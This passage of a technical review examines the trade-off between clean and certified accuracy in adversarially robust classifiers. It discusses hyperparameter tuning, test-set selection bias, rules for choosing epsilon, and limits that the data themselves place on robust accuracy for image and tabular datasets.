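| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 98.77 | 93.43 | 0.73 |
| SABR | 98.75 | 93.55 | 0.75 |
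| MTL-IBP | 98.66 | 93.73 | 0.84 |
| Plain IBP | 98.55 | 93.89 | 0.95 |
| Plain IBP | 98.52 | 94.00 | 0.98 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.98 | 93.22 | 1.52 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.94 | 93.25 | 1.56 |

Among the five SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP networks, higher standard accuracy comes with lower certified accuracy, and each of the five dominates both CROWN-IBP networks. Plain IBP, the oldest of the methods, has the highest certified accuracy. It certifies 57 more images than the network with the highest standard accuracy but classifies 25 fewer correctly. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has probably reached a performance barrier, and they urge caution about small improvements reported on it.

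A search of 300 trials doesn't always find the best settings. With CROWN-IBP, CTBench had already reached 98.48% clean and 93.90% certified accuracy, both higher than the search achieved. Larger training batches may be one reason. Kaulen and colleagues used 512 images per batch to make full use of their hardware, although their early tests suggested that large batches hurt certified training. Certified accuracy also looks harder to improve than clean accuracy. The AD-CERT network of Melis and colleagues has two fewer certified images than the best IBP network but classifies 33 more unaltered images correctly, a difference of about two standard errors.

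On CIFAR-10, the choice of model matters far more. The table shows three plain IBP networks from the front at ε = 8/255, with accuracy losses measured against the 91.3% clean accuracy of CTBench's standard network.

| Position on the front | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest clean accuracy | 62.20 | 28.33 | 29.1 |
| Middle | 56.87 | 32.83 | 34.4 |
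| Highest certified accuracy | 50.98 | 35.35 | 40.3 |

The method, architecture and ε are the same in every row, yet the accuracy loss varies by 11 points. Researchers who tune for certified accuracy alone would report a loss close to the one in the last row. On MNIST, the choice of what to tune for changes the loss by only a quarter of a point, so published MNIST losses depend much less on that choice.

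Too little tuning can also make the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy look worse than it is. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CTBench's CROWN-IBP network had 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy. The search found one with 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, which reduces the loss of clean accuracy from 24 points to 15.

Much of the improvement for plain IBP on CIFAR-10 came from κ, the weight on the loss for unaltered images. Several later papers had dropped this loss term. The listed values appear to be multipliers of the starting κ. If so, the final κ was about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18 for three networks on the front at ε = 2/255. As κ decreased, clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.4% and 69.2%, while certified accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 56.0%. The term is therefore worth keeping if clean accuracy matters.

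A full search on MNIST took between 51 and 140 hours per method, and exact verification of the finalists took another 44 to 306 hours. Kaulen and colleagues also tried a simpler approach for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, varying only α, the weight on the interval loss, over 20 values. The full search was better at ε = 2/255 and about equal at 8/255, as judged by a fast bound, but the simpler approach started from settings experts had already tuned.

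### Choosing settings on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the test images, which they call a common but clearly problematic practice in this field. A test set gives an unbiased estimate only for a model chosen without it. If 300 networks all had a true clean accuracy of 98.5%, each accuracy measured on 10,000 images would have a standard error of 0.12 points. If the networks also made their mistakes independently, the highest measured accuracy would be about 0.35 points too high on average. That is more than the entire 0.25-point loss of the best networks at ε = 0.1, although the actual bias is smaller because real networks share many mistakes.

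To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. The Pareto fronts from test-set tuning dominated those from validation tuning for every method at ε = 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Published clean and certified accuracies from test-set tuning are therefore probably too high, which would make the reported loss in clean accuracy too small unless the standard network was also tuned on the test set.

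The size of the bias is harder to establish. Kaulen and colleagues show these fronts only as plots, and they don't say whether they retrained the chosen networks on the full training set. If they didn't, training on a fifth less data would explain part of the gap. They also didn't run this test on MNIST. Andriushchenko and Hein chose their boosted ensembles using only training data, so their results don't have this bias.

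The search trains each setting only once, so a lucky run can put a mediocre setting on the front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the finalists for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three random starting points, some dominated others on average. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, the five networks on the MNIST front do not differ significantly in clean accuracy. But the threshold is probably too large for MNIST, since clean accuracy varied by only 0.02 points between repeated runs in CTBench.

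### Setting epsilon by attack success

Researchers must also decide which ε to certify. Gerlach and colleagues replace intuition with a calculation for each dataset. They define the attack success rate of a model as

η(ε) = 1 − (certified accuracy at ε) / (clean accuracy),

which is the share of its correct predictions that a change within ε can overturn. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% has η = 10% at the ε where its certified accuracy is 81%. Gerlach and colleagues look for the ε that gives an ordinary random forest an η of about 10%. They prefer a low target because detectors are more likely to notice large changes.

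The procedure trains a forest and starts with a trial value of ε. An exact solver then checks each test example for a harmful change within that ε. The procedure uses the results so far to estimate a better ε and checks again, until η is within two points of the target. It also stores the smallest harmful change found for each example, so later rounds need to check only some of the examples. Gerlach and colleagues repeated this ten times per dataset and used the mean ε.

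They then tuned eight kinds of model for clean and certified accuracy together, treating the ε used in training as one more setting to tune. The next table adds the methods not covered above with the boosted trees, and includes the standard forest for comparison. Each cell gives the median clean accuracy, then the median certified accuracy, over seven runs, in per cent. "Chen forest" and "Chen boosting" use the split rule of Chen and colleagues, and the noisy forest is trained on data with added random noise.

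| Dataset | ε (± standard deviation) | Standard forest | GROOT forest | Chen forest | Noisy forest | TREANT forest | Chen boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 97, 86 | 97, 86 | 95, 88 | 98, 84 | 91, 77 | 95, 87 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 92, 83 | 94, 92 | 94, 88 | 92, 88 | 91, 88 | 91, 80 |
| German credit | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 73, 70 | 70, 69 | 74, 71 | 78, 50 | 69, 66 | 73, 70 |
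| Adult | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 | 85, 84 | 85, 84 | 85, 85 | – | – | 85, 85 |
| Malware | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 58, 41 | 59, 58 | 60, 57 | – | – | 59, 46 |
| Payment fraud | 0.000152 ± 0.000003 | 77, 10 | 77, 76 | 76, 73 | – | – | 74, 41 |

GROOT and Chen forests lose little or no clean accuracy at these values of ε. The largest loss is 3 points, or about six of the 200 test applicants, for GROOT on German credit. On the fraud table, GROOT raises certified accuracy from 10% to 76% with no loss of clean accuracy. The seven runs share one test set, so taking the median reduces the variation from training but not the uncertainty from the small test set.

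The rule was meant to make attacks equally successful on every dataset, but η differs between the forests in the comparison. Dividing the median accuracies gives an η of about 11% on wine and 10% on ionosphere, close to the target. On the other tabular datasets, η is 4% for German credit, 1% for Adult, 29% for malware and 87% for payment fraud. The low values are probably due to tuning the forests for robustness. On the malware dataset, the chosen ε varied widely between repetitions.

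On the fraud table, ε hardly varied, so the likely cause is a sudden jump in η. If thousands of transactions have nearly the same value and a split lies just beside it, a tiny increase in ε can raise η from a few per cent to almost 90%, in which case no ε gives an η of 10%. The procedure also stops when two successive guesses are within about a millionth of each other, so it could stop on either side of such a jump.

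The reference model also affects ε. On Adult, German credit and payment fraud, deeper forests were easier to attack, so the procedure chose a smaller ε for them. Another group could follow the same rule with shallower forests and certify robustness to larger changes on the same data.

Slow verification also makes it harder to select a good model. Gerlach and colleagues allowed each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and verification, so they could try fewer settings for methods that were slow to train or verify. The GROOT and Chen forests train quickly but take 10 to 100 times longer to verify, while Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees verify about ten times faster than they train. TREANT did not finish on the three largest tables.

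### A separate epsilon for every image

Certified accuracy at one ε does not show how close each input came to failing. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues find the largest ε at which each input still has a certificate, which they call its critical ε. If four images have critical values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, three of them have a certificate at ε = 0.02 and two at ε = 0.04. The distribution of critical values therefore gives the certified share at every ε, so a user can choose ε after verification.

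The search repeatedly halves a list of 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399, by checking one near the middle. If the network is certified robust at that value, it is also robust at all smaller ones. If the check finds a change to the image that causes a misclassification, the network is not robust at any larger value either. Eight checks would be enough if all of them finished, but some run out of time or memory. Bosman and colleagues ran two checks at once and needed about 12 per image on average, which took roughly three and a half processor hours per image and network.

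The experiment covered 12 fully connected MNIST networks from earlier verification research, none of them trained for robustness, and used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. The table gives each network's accuracy on the full test set and the mean critical ε over the test images it classified correctly.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean critical ε |
|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6 | 0.038 |
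| net_256x2 | 99.5 | 0.034 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0 | 0.067 |
| net_256x6 | 97.8 | 0.064 |
| relu_6_200 | 96.9 | 0.067 |
| relu_6_100 | 96.8 | 0.063 |
| relu_3_100 | 96.8 | 0.057 |
| relu_3_50 | 96.2 | 0.052 |
| relu_9_200 | 95.6 | 0.067 |
| relu_9_100 | 95.6 | 0.057 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1 | 0.068 |
| nn | 75.7 | 0.027 |

More accurate networks are not consistently less robust here. The least accurate network also has the smallest mean critical ε. Three networks are on the front for these two measures: net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. Moving from net to net_256x4 loses 0.6 points of clean accuracy and raises the mean critical ε by about three quarters. Moving on to relu_4_1024 loses another 4.9 points for a gain of 0.001, which is half the spacing between the tested values. For most purposes, net_256x4 is the obvious choice. (The accuracies of the top two networks are surprisingly high for fully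 connected networks, since CTBench's convolutional standard network reached 99.50%.)

A change in ranking can be visible in the full distribution but not in the mean. Bosman and colleagues compare net and relu_4_1024 on the training images at two values of ε. Their percentages exclude images that a network misclassifies before any perturbation. Multiplying each percentage by the number of images the network classifies correctly (99 for net and 93 for relu_4_1024) gives its certified accuracy on all 100 images.

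| Network | Clean accuracy on the 100 images (%) | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.012 (%) | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.04 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99 | 99 | 49 |
| relu_4_1024 | 93 | 86 | 61 |

At ε = 0.012, net dominates relu_4_1024, so choosing between them involves no trade-off. At ε = 0.04, neither dominates, and the network with more certificates has 6 points lower clean accuracy. The same two models can therefore appear to show a trade-off between robustness and accuracy at one ε but not at another. However, with only 100 images, the 12-point difference at ε = 0.04 has an uncertainty of about ±14 points by the unpaired formula.

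If critical ε values followed a simple distribution, a small sample would be enough to estimate certified accuracy at any ε. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε is normally distributed. Suppose the critical ε has a median of 0.05 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. On the log scale, ε = 0.1 is then log(2)/0.5 = 1.39 standard deviations above the median, so about 8% of correctly classified images would have a certificate at that ε. Such extrapolation is risky because a test on 100 images can easily miss departures from a log-normal distribution. With 400 images, the test did reject that distribution, a result Bosman and colleagues attribute to the test's sensitivity in large samples of rounded values.

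The distributions were similar for training and test images, so a user could compare networks on the training images and leave the test set unused. But the rankings of individual test images differed considerably between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.39. A user who cares about particular inputs would have to check them in each network.

Bosman and colleagues also trained robust versions of relu_4_1024 and nn, and the measured change in accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. Training against a one-step attack at ε = 0.2 raised clean accuracy from 94.1% to 97.8% for relu_4_1024 and from 75.7% to 91.0% for nn. Robustness is unlikely to have caused such large gains. Bosman and colleagues tuned the settings for the robust networks but took the standard ones ready-made from earlier work. Training against a stronger attack at ε = 0.3 gave clean accuracies of 78.2% for relu_4_1024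 and 80.2% for nn. Depending on the robust version chosen, relu_4_1024 therefore gains 3.7 points of clean accuracy or loses 15.9.

### Three rules for choosing epsilon

Researchers working with tabular data have used three rules for choosing ε: keep the loss of clean accuracy small, keep the attainable robust accuracy high, or make attacks on a standard model equally successful across datasets. A made-up example with two datasets shows why the rule matters.

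| Dataset | ε | Clean-accuracy loss (points) | Best attainable robust accuracy (%) | Attack success on a standard forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.02 | 1 | 99 | 10 |
| P | 0.05 | 2 | 97 | 30 |
| P | 0.10 | 6 | 90 | 70 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0 | 97 | 2 |
| Q | 0.05 | 1 | 90 | 5 |
| Q | 0.10 | 2 | 80 | 10 |

Limiting the accuracy loss to 2 points gives ε = 0.05 for P and 0.10 for Q. Requiring an attainable accuracy of 90% gives ε = 0.10 for P, with a loss of 6 points, and 0.05 for Q, with a loss of 1 point. Using an attack success of 10% gives ε = 0.02 for P, with a loss of 1 point, and 0.10 for Q, with a loss of 2 points. P therefore loses more than Q under the second rule and less under the third, although the data and the models are the same.

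If a researcher chooses ε to keep the loss of accuracy small, the losses on different datasets can't be meaningfully compared, because the choice of ε has already limited them. Andriushchenko and Hein lowered ε in this way for diabetes and RNA, so the losses of 4.5 and 3.5 points cannot show which of those datasets is more affected by robust training. Datasets can instead be compared by the ε that each tolerates for the same loss, but this requires a fixed limit on the loss, and Andriushchenko and Hein aimed only for an acceptable error.

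Vos and Verwer's ROCT experiments used the second rule, with an upper bound on the robust accuracy of any classifier. If ε is chosen so that every dataset has the same bound, one can compare how close a method comes to that bound on each dataset. For example, if the bound is 90% and a method reaches 88% on one table but 70% on another, the bound doesn't explain the lower score. Losses in clean accuracy are also comparable, but only in the sense that the data limit robustness equally. However, the rule may allow unrealistic changes to the inputs. For breast cancer and cylinder bands, it led to ε values as high as 0.45, almost half of each feature's range.

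If attacks cause standard forests to lose the same share of their correct predictions on two tables, say a tenth, one can compare how much clean accuracy is lost on each table by preventing this. The comparison is only as good as the match in attack success, which Gerlach and colleagues achieved on two of their six tables. The values of ε also differ by a factor of about 400 between German credit and payment fraud, so similar accuracy losses on those tables do not mean similar resistance to measurement errors.

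For the ionosphere data, Vos and Verwer chose epsilon values of 0.2, 0.28 and 0.36, while Gerlach and colleagues' procedure gave 0.04. If both groups scaled the features from 0 to 1, these values differ by a factor of five to nine. A standard forest still has a certified accuracy of 83% at 0.04, so robust training can improve it only a little, whereas a standard tree has only 31% at 0.2.

None of the three rules lets us compare how much accuracy classifiers lose on two datasets under the same change to the input. That comparison requires the same ε on features with the same scale and meaning. For example, Wong and Kolter used 0.1 for images of both digits and clothing, and measured losses of 0.7 and 12.4 points. This is rarely possible with tabular data, because changing blood glucose by a tenth of its range is a different kind of change from changing age by a tenth of its range. For deploying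 a model, a better starting point is the error of the measuring instrument or the size of the changes a plausible attacker could make, even if each feature then has its own limit.

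## How much of the loss the data force

The data limit how far improving the training or choosing a better model can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. If two patients have nearly identical measurements but different diagnoses, no classifier can be right about both and also keep its predictions the same under every small change to the measurements. How often this happens depends on how far apart examples with different labels are relative to ε.

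### Two examples with different labels

Let d be the l-infinity distance between two examples with different labels.

| Distance | Certificates possible | Correct answers possible |
|---|---|---|
| d > 2ε | both | both |
| ε < d ≤ 2ε | one | both |
| d ≤ ε | one | only one if either has a certificate |

With one feature and ε = 0.1, two examples with different labels at 0.40 and 0.65 have separate balls, so a threshold between 0.50 and 0.55 certifies both. Examples at 0.40 and 0.55 have balls that overlap between 0.45 and 0.50. The classifier can give each point in the overlap only one label, so at most one example can be certified. The classifier can still label the other correctly, because it lies outside the certified example's ball. Examples at 0.40 and 0.47 lie inside each other's balls, so certifying one means misclassifying the other.

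A limit on certified accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily limit clean accuracy. In a dataset made up of isolated pairs at a distance of 1.5ε, no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 50%, but a classifier can reach 50% and still label every example correctly. Even pairs closer than ε don't force an error on their own, because a classifier can label both examples in a pair correctly if it certifies neither.

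### Separation in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest l-infinity distance between images with different labels in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
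|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images leaves out three of the 73,257 images because they were very noisy or were duplicates with different labels. Restricted ImageNet has a handful of similar cases. Every distance in the table is more than 2ε. The MNIST images are also far enough apart for ε = 0.3, where the best certified networks still lose about 0.65 points of clean accuracy. At ε = 0.4, no classifier could be both correct and robust on the two closest training images with different labels.

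Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible examples with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. Moving an example by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the answer stays the same. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on these datasets comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

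The proof needs the distances between all possible images, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that conflicting images must be rare if none turn up in the test sets.

A harder problem is that the classifier in the proof uses every possible member of each class, while a learner has only the training images. Suppose a test image of a 4 is 0.90 from the nearest training 4 and 0.85 from the nearest training 9. The two digits are well separated for ε = 0.3, but copying the label of the nearest training image gives the wrong answer.

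The table shows how much this matters in Yang and colleagues' experiments with TRADES, a type of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its output within the ball. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Standard network: clean | TRADES: clean | TRADES under attack: training images | TRADES under attack: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.51 | 99.59 | 99.53 | 98.73 |
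| SVHN | 95.85 | 91.83 | 82.00 | 58.12 |
| SVHN with dropout | 96.66 | 93.46 | 69.21 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.81 | 84.46 | 91.23 | 48.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the network withstands the attack on 91% of the training images but only 49% of the test images, so it can represent a classifier that is robust on the training data. On SVHN, dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, narrowed the gap between training and test robustness and cut the loss of clean accuracy from 4.0 points to 3.2. These networks have no certificates, so their true robustness may be lower than measured.

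*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. If that is right, the data force part of the loss because the sample is too small, not because the classes are too close together, and more images could reduce that part.

### Counting conflicts with a matching

Many tables do contain conflicting examples. Vos and Verwer count the conflicts to find an upper limit on the certified accuracy of any two-class model. They draw a line between every two examples that have different labels and overlapping balls. At least one example on each line must go without a certificate. A matching is a set of lines that share no examples, so a matching of m lines means at least m examples without a certificate. With n examples, certified accuracy is at most

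1 − m/n,

where m is the size of the largest matching.

Six made-up examples with one feature and ε = 0.1 show how this works. Class A has the values 0.10, 0.40 and 0.62, and class B has 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. Lines connect 0.40 with 0.55, 0.55 with 0.62, and 0.62 with 0.70. The largest matching consists of the first and last lines, so at most four of the six examples can have certificates. A threshold between 0.50 and 0.55 reaches this limit by certifying 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90.

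This classifier also labels 0.55 correctly, so its only clean error is on 0.62, which lies within 0.1 of the certified example at 0.70. Any other way of certifying four examples also causes at least one clean error. A classifier with three thresholds can label all six examples correctly, but it certifies at most three of them. The matching shows that two examples must lose their certificates, but a classifier is forced to mislabel one example only if it certifies the other four.

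To test optimal trees, Vos and Verwer chose values of ε that put this limit a quarter, half and three quarters of the way down its range. If the range runs from 100% to the share of the largest class, the limits are roughly as follows.

| Dataset | ε | Limit on certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 | 89, 78, 67 |
| Blood transfusion | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 94, 88, 82 |
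| Breast cancer | 0.28, 0.39, 0.45 | 91, 83, 74 |
| Cylinder bands | 0.23, 0.28, 0.45 | 91, 82, 73 |
| Diabetes | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 | 91, 83, 74 |
| Haberman | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 93, 87, 80 |
| Ionosphere | 0.20, 0.28, 0.36 | 91, 82, 73 |
| Wine | 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 91, 82, 72 |

The tabular datasets differ widely in how much a given ε limits accuracy. An ε of 0.1 causes no conflicts in the cylinder-bands data, but in the blood-transfusion data it lowers the limit on accuracy to what a classifier would get by always giving the same answer.

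The breast-cancer table shows that a limit on certificates need not reduce clean accuracy. At ε = 0.28 about 9% of patients cannot be certified, yet Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees, trained for ε = 0.3, misclassified only one of 137 patients on unaltered data. On diabetes, at most about 91% of patients can be certified at ε = 0.05, but the optimal trees certified 65%. Conflicts between pairs of patients explain little of that shortfall.

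The limit can also be too high, because it is based only on conflicts within the sample. A small sample may contain few close pairs even if the diagnosis is uncertain for many patients. Adding patients would reveal more conflicts and lower the limit.

### Removing the conflicts before training

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, used the same matching to make nearest-neighbour classification more robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training example. They prove that where labels are uncertain, its robustness shrinks to zero as the training set grows, because an example with the other label eventually turns up arbitrarily close to any input. Its accuracy can still remain high. If the best possible classifier has an error of 5%, the nearest-neighbour error approaches 2 × 0.05 ×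 0.95 = 9.5%.

Their remedy is to delete training examples until those with different labels are far apart, while keeping every example whose label is clear from its neighbours. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, drop the requirement to keep those examples and delete as few as possible, which they call adversarial pruning. For two classes, the matching gives an exact solution for the smallest set to delete. In the six-point example, pruning could delete 0.55 and 0.62.

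Pruning approximates the r-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r when the full data distribution is known. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers trained on pruned data converge towards this classifier as the sample grows.

The next table shows the share of training examples that pruning kept and the clean accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier, in per cent. Each cell lists results for separation settings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The image tasks use 25 features computed from the pixels, so distances in those tasks can't be compared with changes to pixels.

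| Task | Examples kept | Clean accuracy, unpruned | Clean accuracy, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian credit | 99, 93, 87 | 80.5 | 80.0, 82.0, 82.5 |
| Breast cancer | 100, 98, 95 | 95.0 | 95.0, 95.0, 96.5 |
| Forest cover | 95, 71, 69 | 72.5 | 70.0, 68.5, 67.5 |
| Diabetes | 94, 67, 65 | 69.5 | 70.0, 66.0, 66.0 |
| Fourclass (two features) | 84, 68, 67 | 100.0 | 96.0, 75.0, 56.5 |
| Half-moons (two features) | 85, 57, 50 | 92.0 | 91.5, 84.0, 48.0 |
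| T-shirts and shirts | 96, 61, 50 | 80.0 | 82.0, 76.5, 49.5 |
| Dresses and sandals | 100, 87, 68 | 100.0 | 100.0, 98.0, 94.5 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 100, 86, 52 | 97.5 | 97.5, 96.5, 81.0 |

The share of examples that pruning keeps equals the matching limit on the training data, but it isn't clear for which ε. The paper says that a setting of r leaves examples with different labels at least 2r apart, which would make ε equal to r. The numbers fit a distance of r better, which would make ε equal to r/2. On diabetes, pruning at 0.1 keeps 94% of patients, whereas Vos and Verwer's choices imply a limit of about 74% at ε = 0.09. If the distance is r, the three settings correspond to ε values of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25.

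Each test set has 200 examples, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. At a setting of 0.5, accuracy falls by 30.5 points on T-shirts versus shirts and by 16.5 points on the digits 1 versus 7. The largest drops at this setting, about 44 points each, are on the two-feature tasks, where the classes lie close together along much of their boundary. On Fourclass, the unpruned classifier makes no errors, so the classes barely overlap, yet pruning at 0.3 lowers accuracy by 25 points.

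Some of the loss after pruning comes from the classifier rather than the data. On the half-moons at a setting of 0.3, nearest neighbours reached 84.0% accuracy, a random forest 75.5% and a single tree 67.0%, all trained on the same pruned examples.

### When the classes overlap

In many tabular datasets, the same measurements can belong to either class, so even the best classifier makes errors. Whether robustness adds to those errors depends on the shape and size of the classes. Suppose a single feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class, with a mean of −1 in class A and 1 in class B, and let ε be 0.5.

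An attacker moves examples of A up by 0.5 and examples of B down by 0.5. The best robust threshold is therefore the best ordinary threshold for classes with means of −0.5 and 0.5. If the classes are equally common, this threshold and the best threshold for clean accuracy are both 0 by symmetry. Choosing the robust threshold therefore loses no clean accuracy. Clean error is 15.9% and robust error is 30.9%.

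Now suppose 80% of examples belong to A. The best threshold is where the two classes, weighted by their shares, are equally likely, which is at

t = ln(0.8/0.2) / (2(1 − ε)).

This gives 0.69 without an attacker (ε = 0) and 1.39 with ε = 0.5. Moving the threshold protects more of the common class but misclassifies more of the rare one.

| | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 1.39 | Always answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
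| Clean error (%) | 11.2 | 13.7 | 20.0 |
| Robust error (%) | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.0 |

The robust threshold loses 2.5 points of clean accuracy and gains only 2.2 points of robust accuracy. No training method can avoid this loss while keeping the lowest robust error. As ε approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity and the best robust classifier always predicts A, for a loss of 8.8 points. Several of the robust trees on unbalanced tables also predicted a single class for every input.

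### A distribution built to force a loss

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution for which high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy, even when the classes are equally common. As Yang and colleagues describe it, one feature is the label itself (+1 or −1), occasionally with the wrong sign. Each of the many other features is only weakly related to the label, with a mean slightly above zero in one class and slightly below zero in the other.

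In a made-up version, the first feature is right 95% of the time, and 100 independent weak features each have a mean of 0.3 or −0.3, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with ε = 0.6 can shift every weak feature by the full distance between the class means, which gives attacked positive examples the same distribution of weak features as unaltered negative ones. The attacker cannot change the first feature's sign, so a classifier that uses only that feature has a clean and robust accuracy of 95%, which is 4.9 points below the clean accuracy from the weak features.

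No classifier can combine near-perfect clean accuracy with high robust accuracy on these data. An attacked positive example whose first feature is right looks the same as an unaltered negative example whose first feature is wrong, so the classifier can label only one of them correctly. The first feature is wrong in 5% of examples. If clean accuracy is 99%, the classifier mislabels at most a fifth of these, so under attack it can correctly label at most a fifth of the other 95%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

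Yang and colleagues reply that these classes overlap and that the result requires an ε at least as large as the distance between the class means on the weak features. They consider neither condition realistic for images. However, their measurements could not detect such overlap. If two examples with different labels are drawn at random from the made-up version, the chance that they differ by at most 2ε = 1.2 on all 100 weak features is about 10⁻²⁵. A sample of any practical size would therefore look separated, even though no classifier is both accurate and robust on the distribution. With hundreds of features, a large distance between the closest examples with different labels is weak evidence that robustness requires no loss of accuracy. For MNIST, the networks that are both accurate and hard to attack are better evidence.

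### Limits from estimated class densities

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun try to calculate the limit from the overlap between classes. They reason that a robust classifier must spread each example's label over its whole ball, so training for robustness amounts to fitting a blurred version of the data. They prove that this blurring never lowers the Bayes error, which is the lowest error any classifier can have on a distribution.

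With ε = 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error on two artificial datasets with two features each, from 8.5% to 9.2% on Moons and from 5.4% to 9.7% on Chan. Zhang and Sun attribute the larger rise to the sharper changes in density in the Chan data. On Moons, where the formulas for the classes are known, a standard network had a clean accuracy of 91.23%, close to the best possible 91.46%. Certified training lowered clean accuracy to 89.66% and gave a certified accuracy of 84.24%, below the calculated limit of 85.72%.

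However, blurring can raise the Bayes error without reducing clean accuracy. In the example with two equally common normal classes, blurring raises the Bayes error from 15.9% to 16.8%, but the best threshold stays at 0, so the error on the original data stays at 15.9%.

For real images, nobody knows the class densities. Zhang and Sun estimate them by placing a small bump of probability around each image, which is very imprecise with 784 or more features. Their estimated upper limit on certified accuracy is about 75% for Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1 and 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. The Fashion-MNIST limit is too low, since Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees have a certified accuracy of 76.8% at the same ε.

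The density estimates may be part of the problem, but the formula itself can also overstate the loss. It blurs the classes, rules out every point within ε of both blurred classes, and then measures how much of the blurred data lies there, so it counts the perturbation twice. With ε = 0.1 and two equally common examples, one from each class, at 0.40 and 0.65, the blurred classes cover 0.30 to 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.75. The formula rules out everything from 0.45 to 0.60, which contains a quarter of the blurred data, and so gives a limit of 75%, even though a threshold at 0.525 certifies both examples.

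Zhang and Sun object to the separation argument without relying on this formula. They point out that photographs lose information, so some images have no certain label, and that human annotators disagreed on over a third of a relabelled set of CIFAR-10 images. Errors can therefore be unavoidable even when such images are far apart. But uncertain labels also limit standard classifiers, and they add to the clean-accuracy loss only if robustness changes which label is the best guess.

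A weaker guarantee may relax the limit. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers robustness that only has to hold with high probability over the changes in the ball. The limit on this kind of robustness corresponds to the limit on full robustness within a much smaller ball.

### Which limit applies to which dataset

There is strong evidence that the data force little or no loss on MNIST. Differently labelled images are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust at ε = 0.3, most pixels are nearly black or white, and adversarial training gives networks that are almost as accurate as standard ones. The remaining loss in certified networks more likely comes from certified training or from the limited number of examples.

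The answer for Fashion-MNIST is less clear, because some of its classes look alike. Nearest neighbours separated dresses from sandals perfectly, but misclassified a fifth of T-shirts and shirts before any pruning. Overlap between similar classes could therefore force some loss, but the boosted-tree results show that it cannot explain most of the 12.4 points that Wong and Kolter's network lost.

On the breast-cancer table, conflicts between patients limit certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 but barely affect clean accuracy. The diabetes table more closely resembles the unequal normal classes. Its standard models beat always predicting the same class by only about ten points, and about two thirds of the patients belong to one class. The data could plausibly force a loss of accuracy there, but the observed loss is too uncertain to test this.

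The RNA table has the clearest loss but the least evidence about its cause. None of these studies measured its separation or its matching limit. Better training cut the loss at ε = 0.025 from 6.8 points to 3.5, so at least 3.3 points of the loss were avoidable. Computing the matching limit could show whether conflicts restrict certified accuracy at that ε. The table suits this test because it has eight features and over 270,000 test examples, so any close pairs should appear in the sample.
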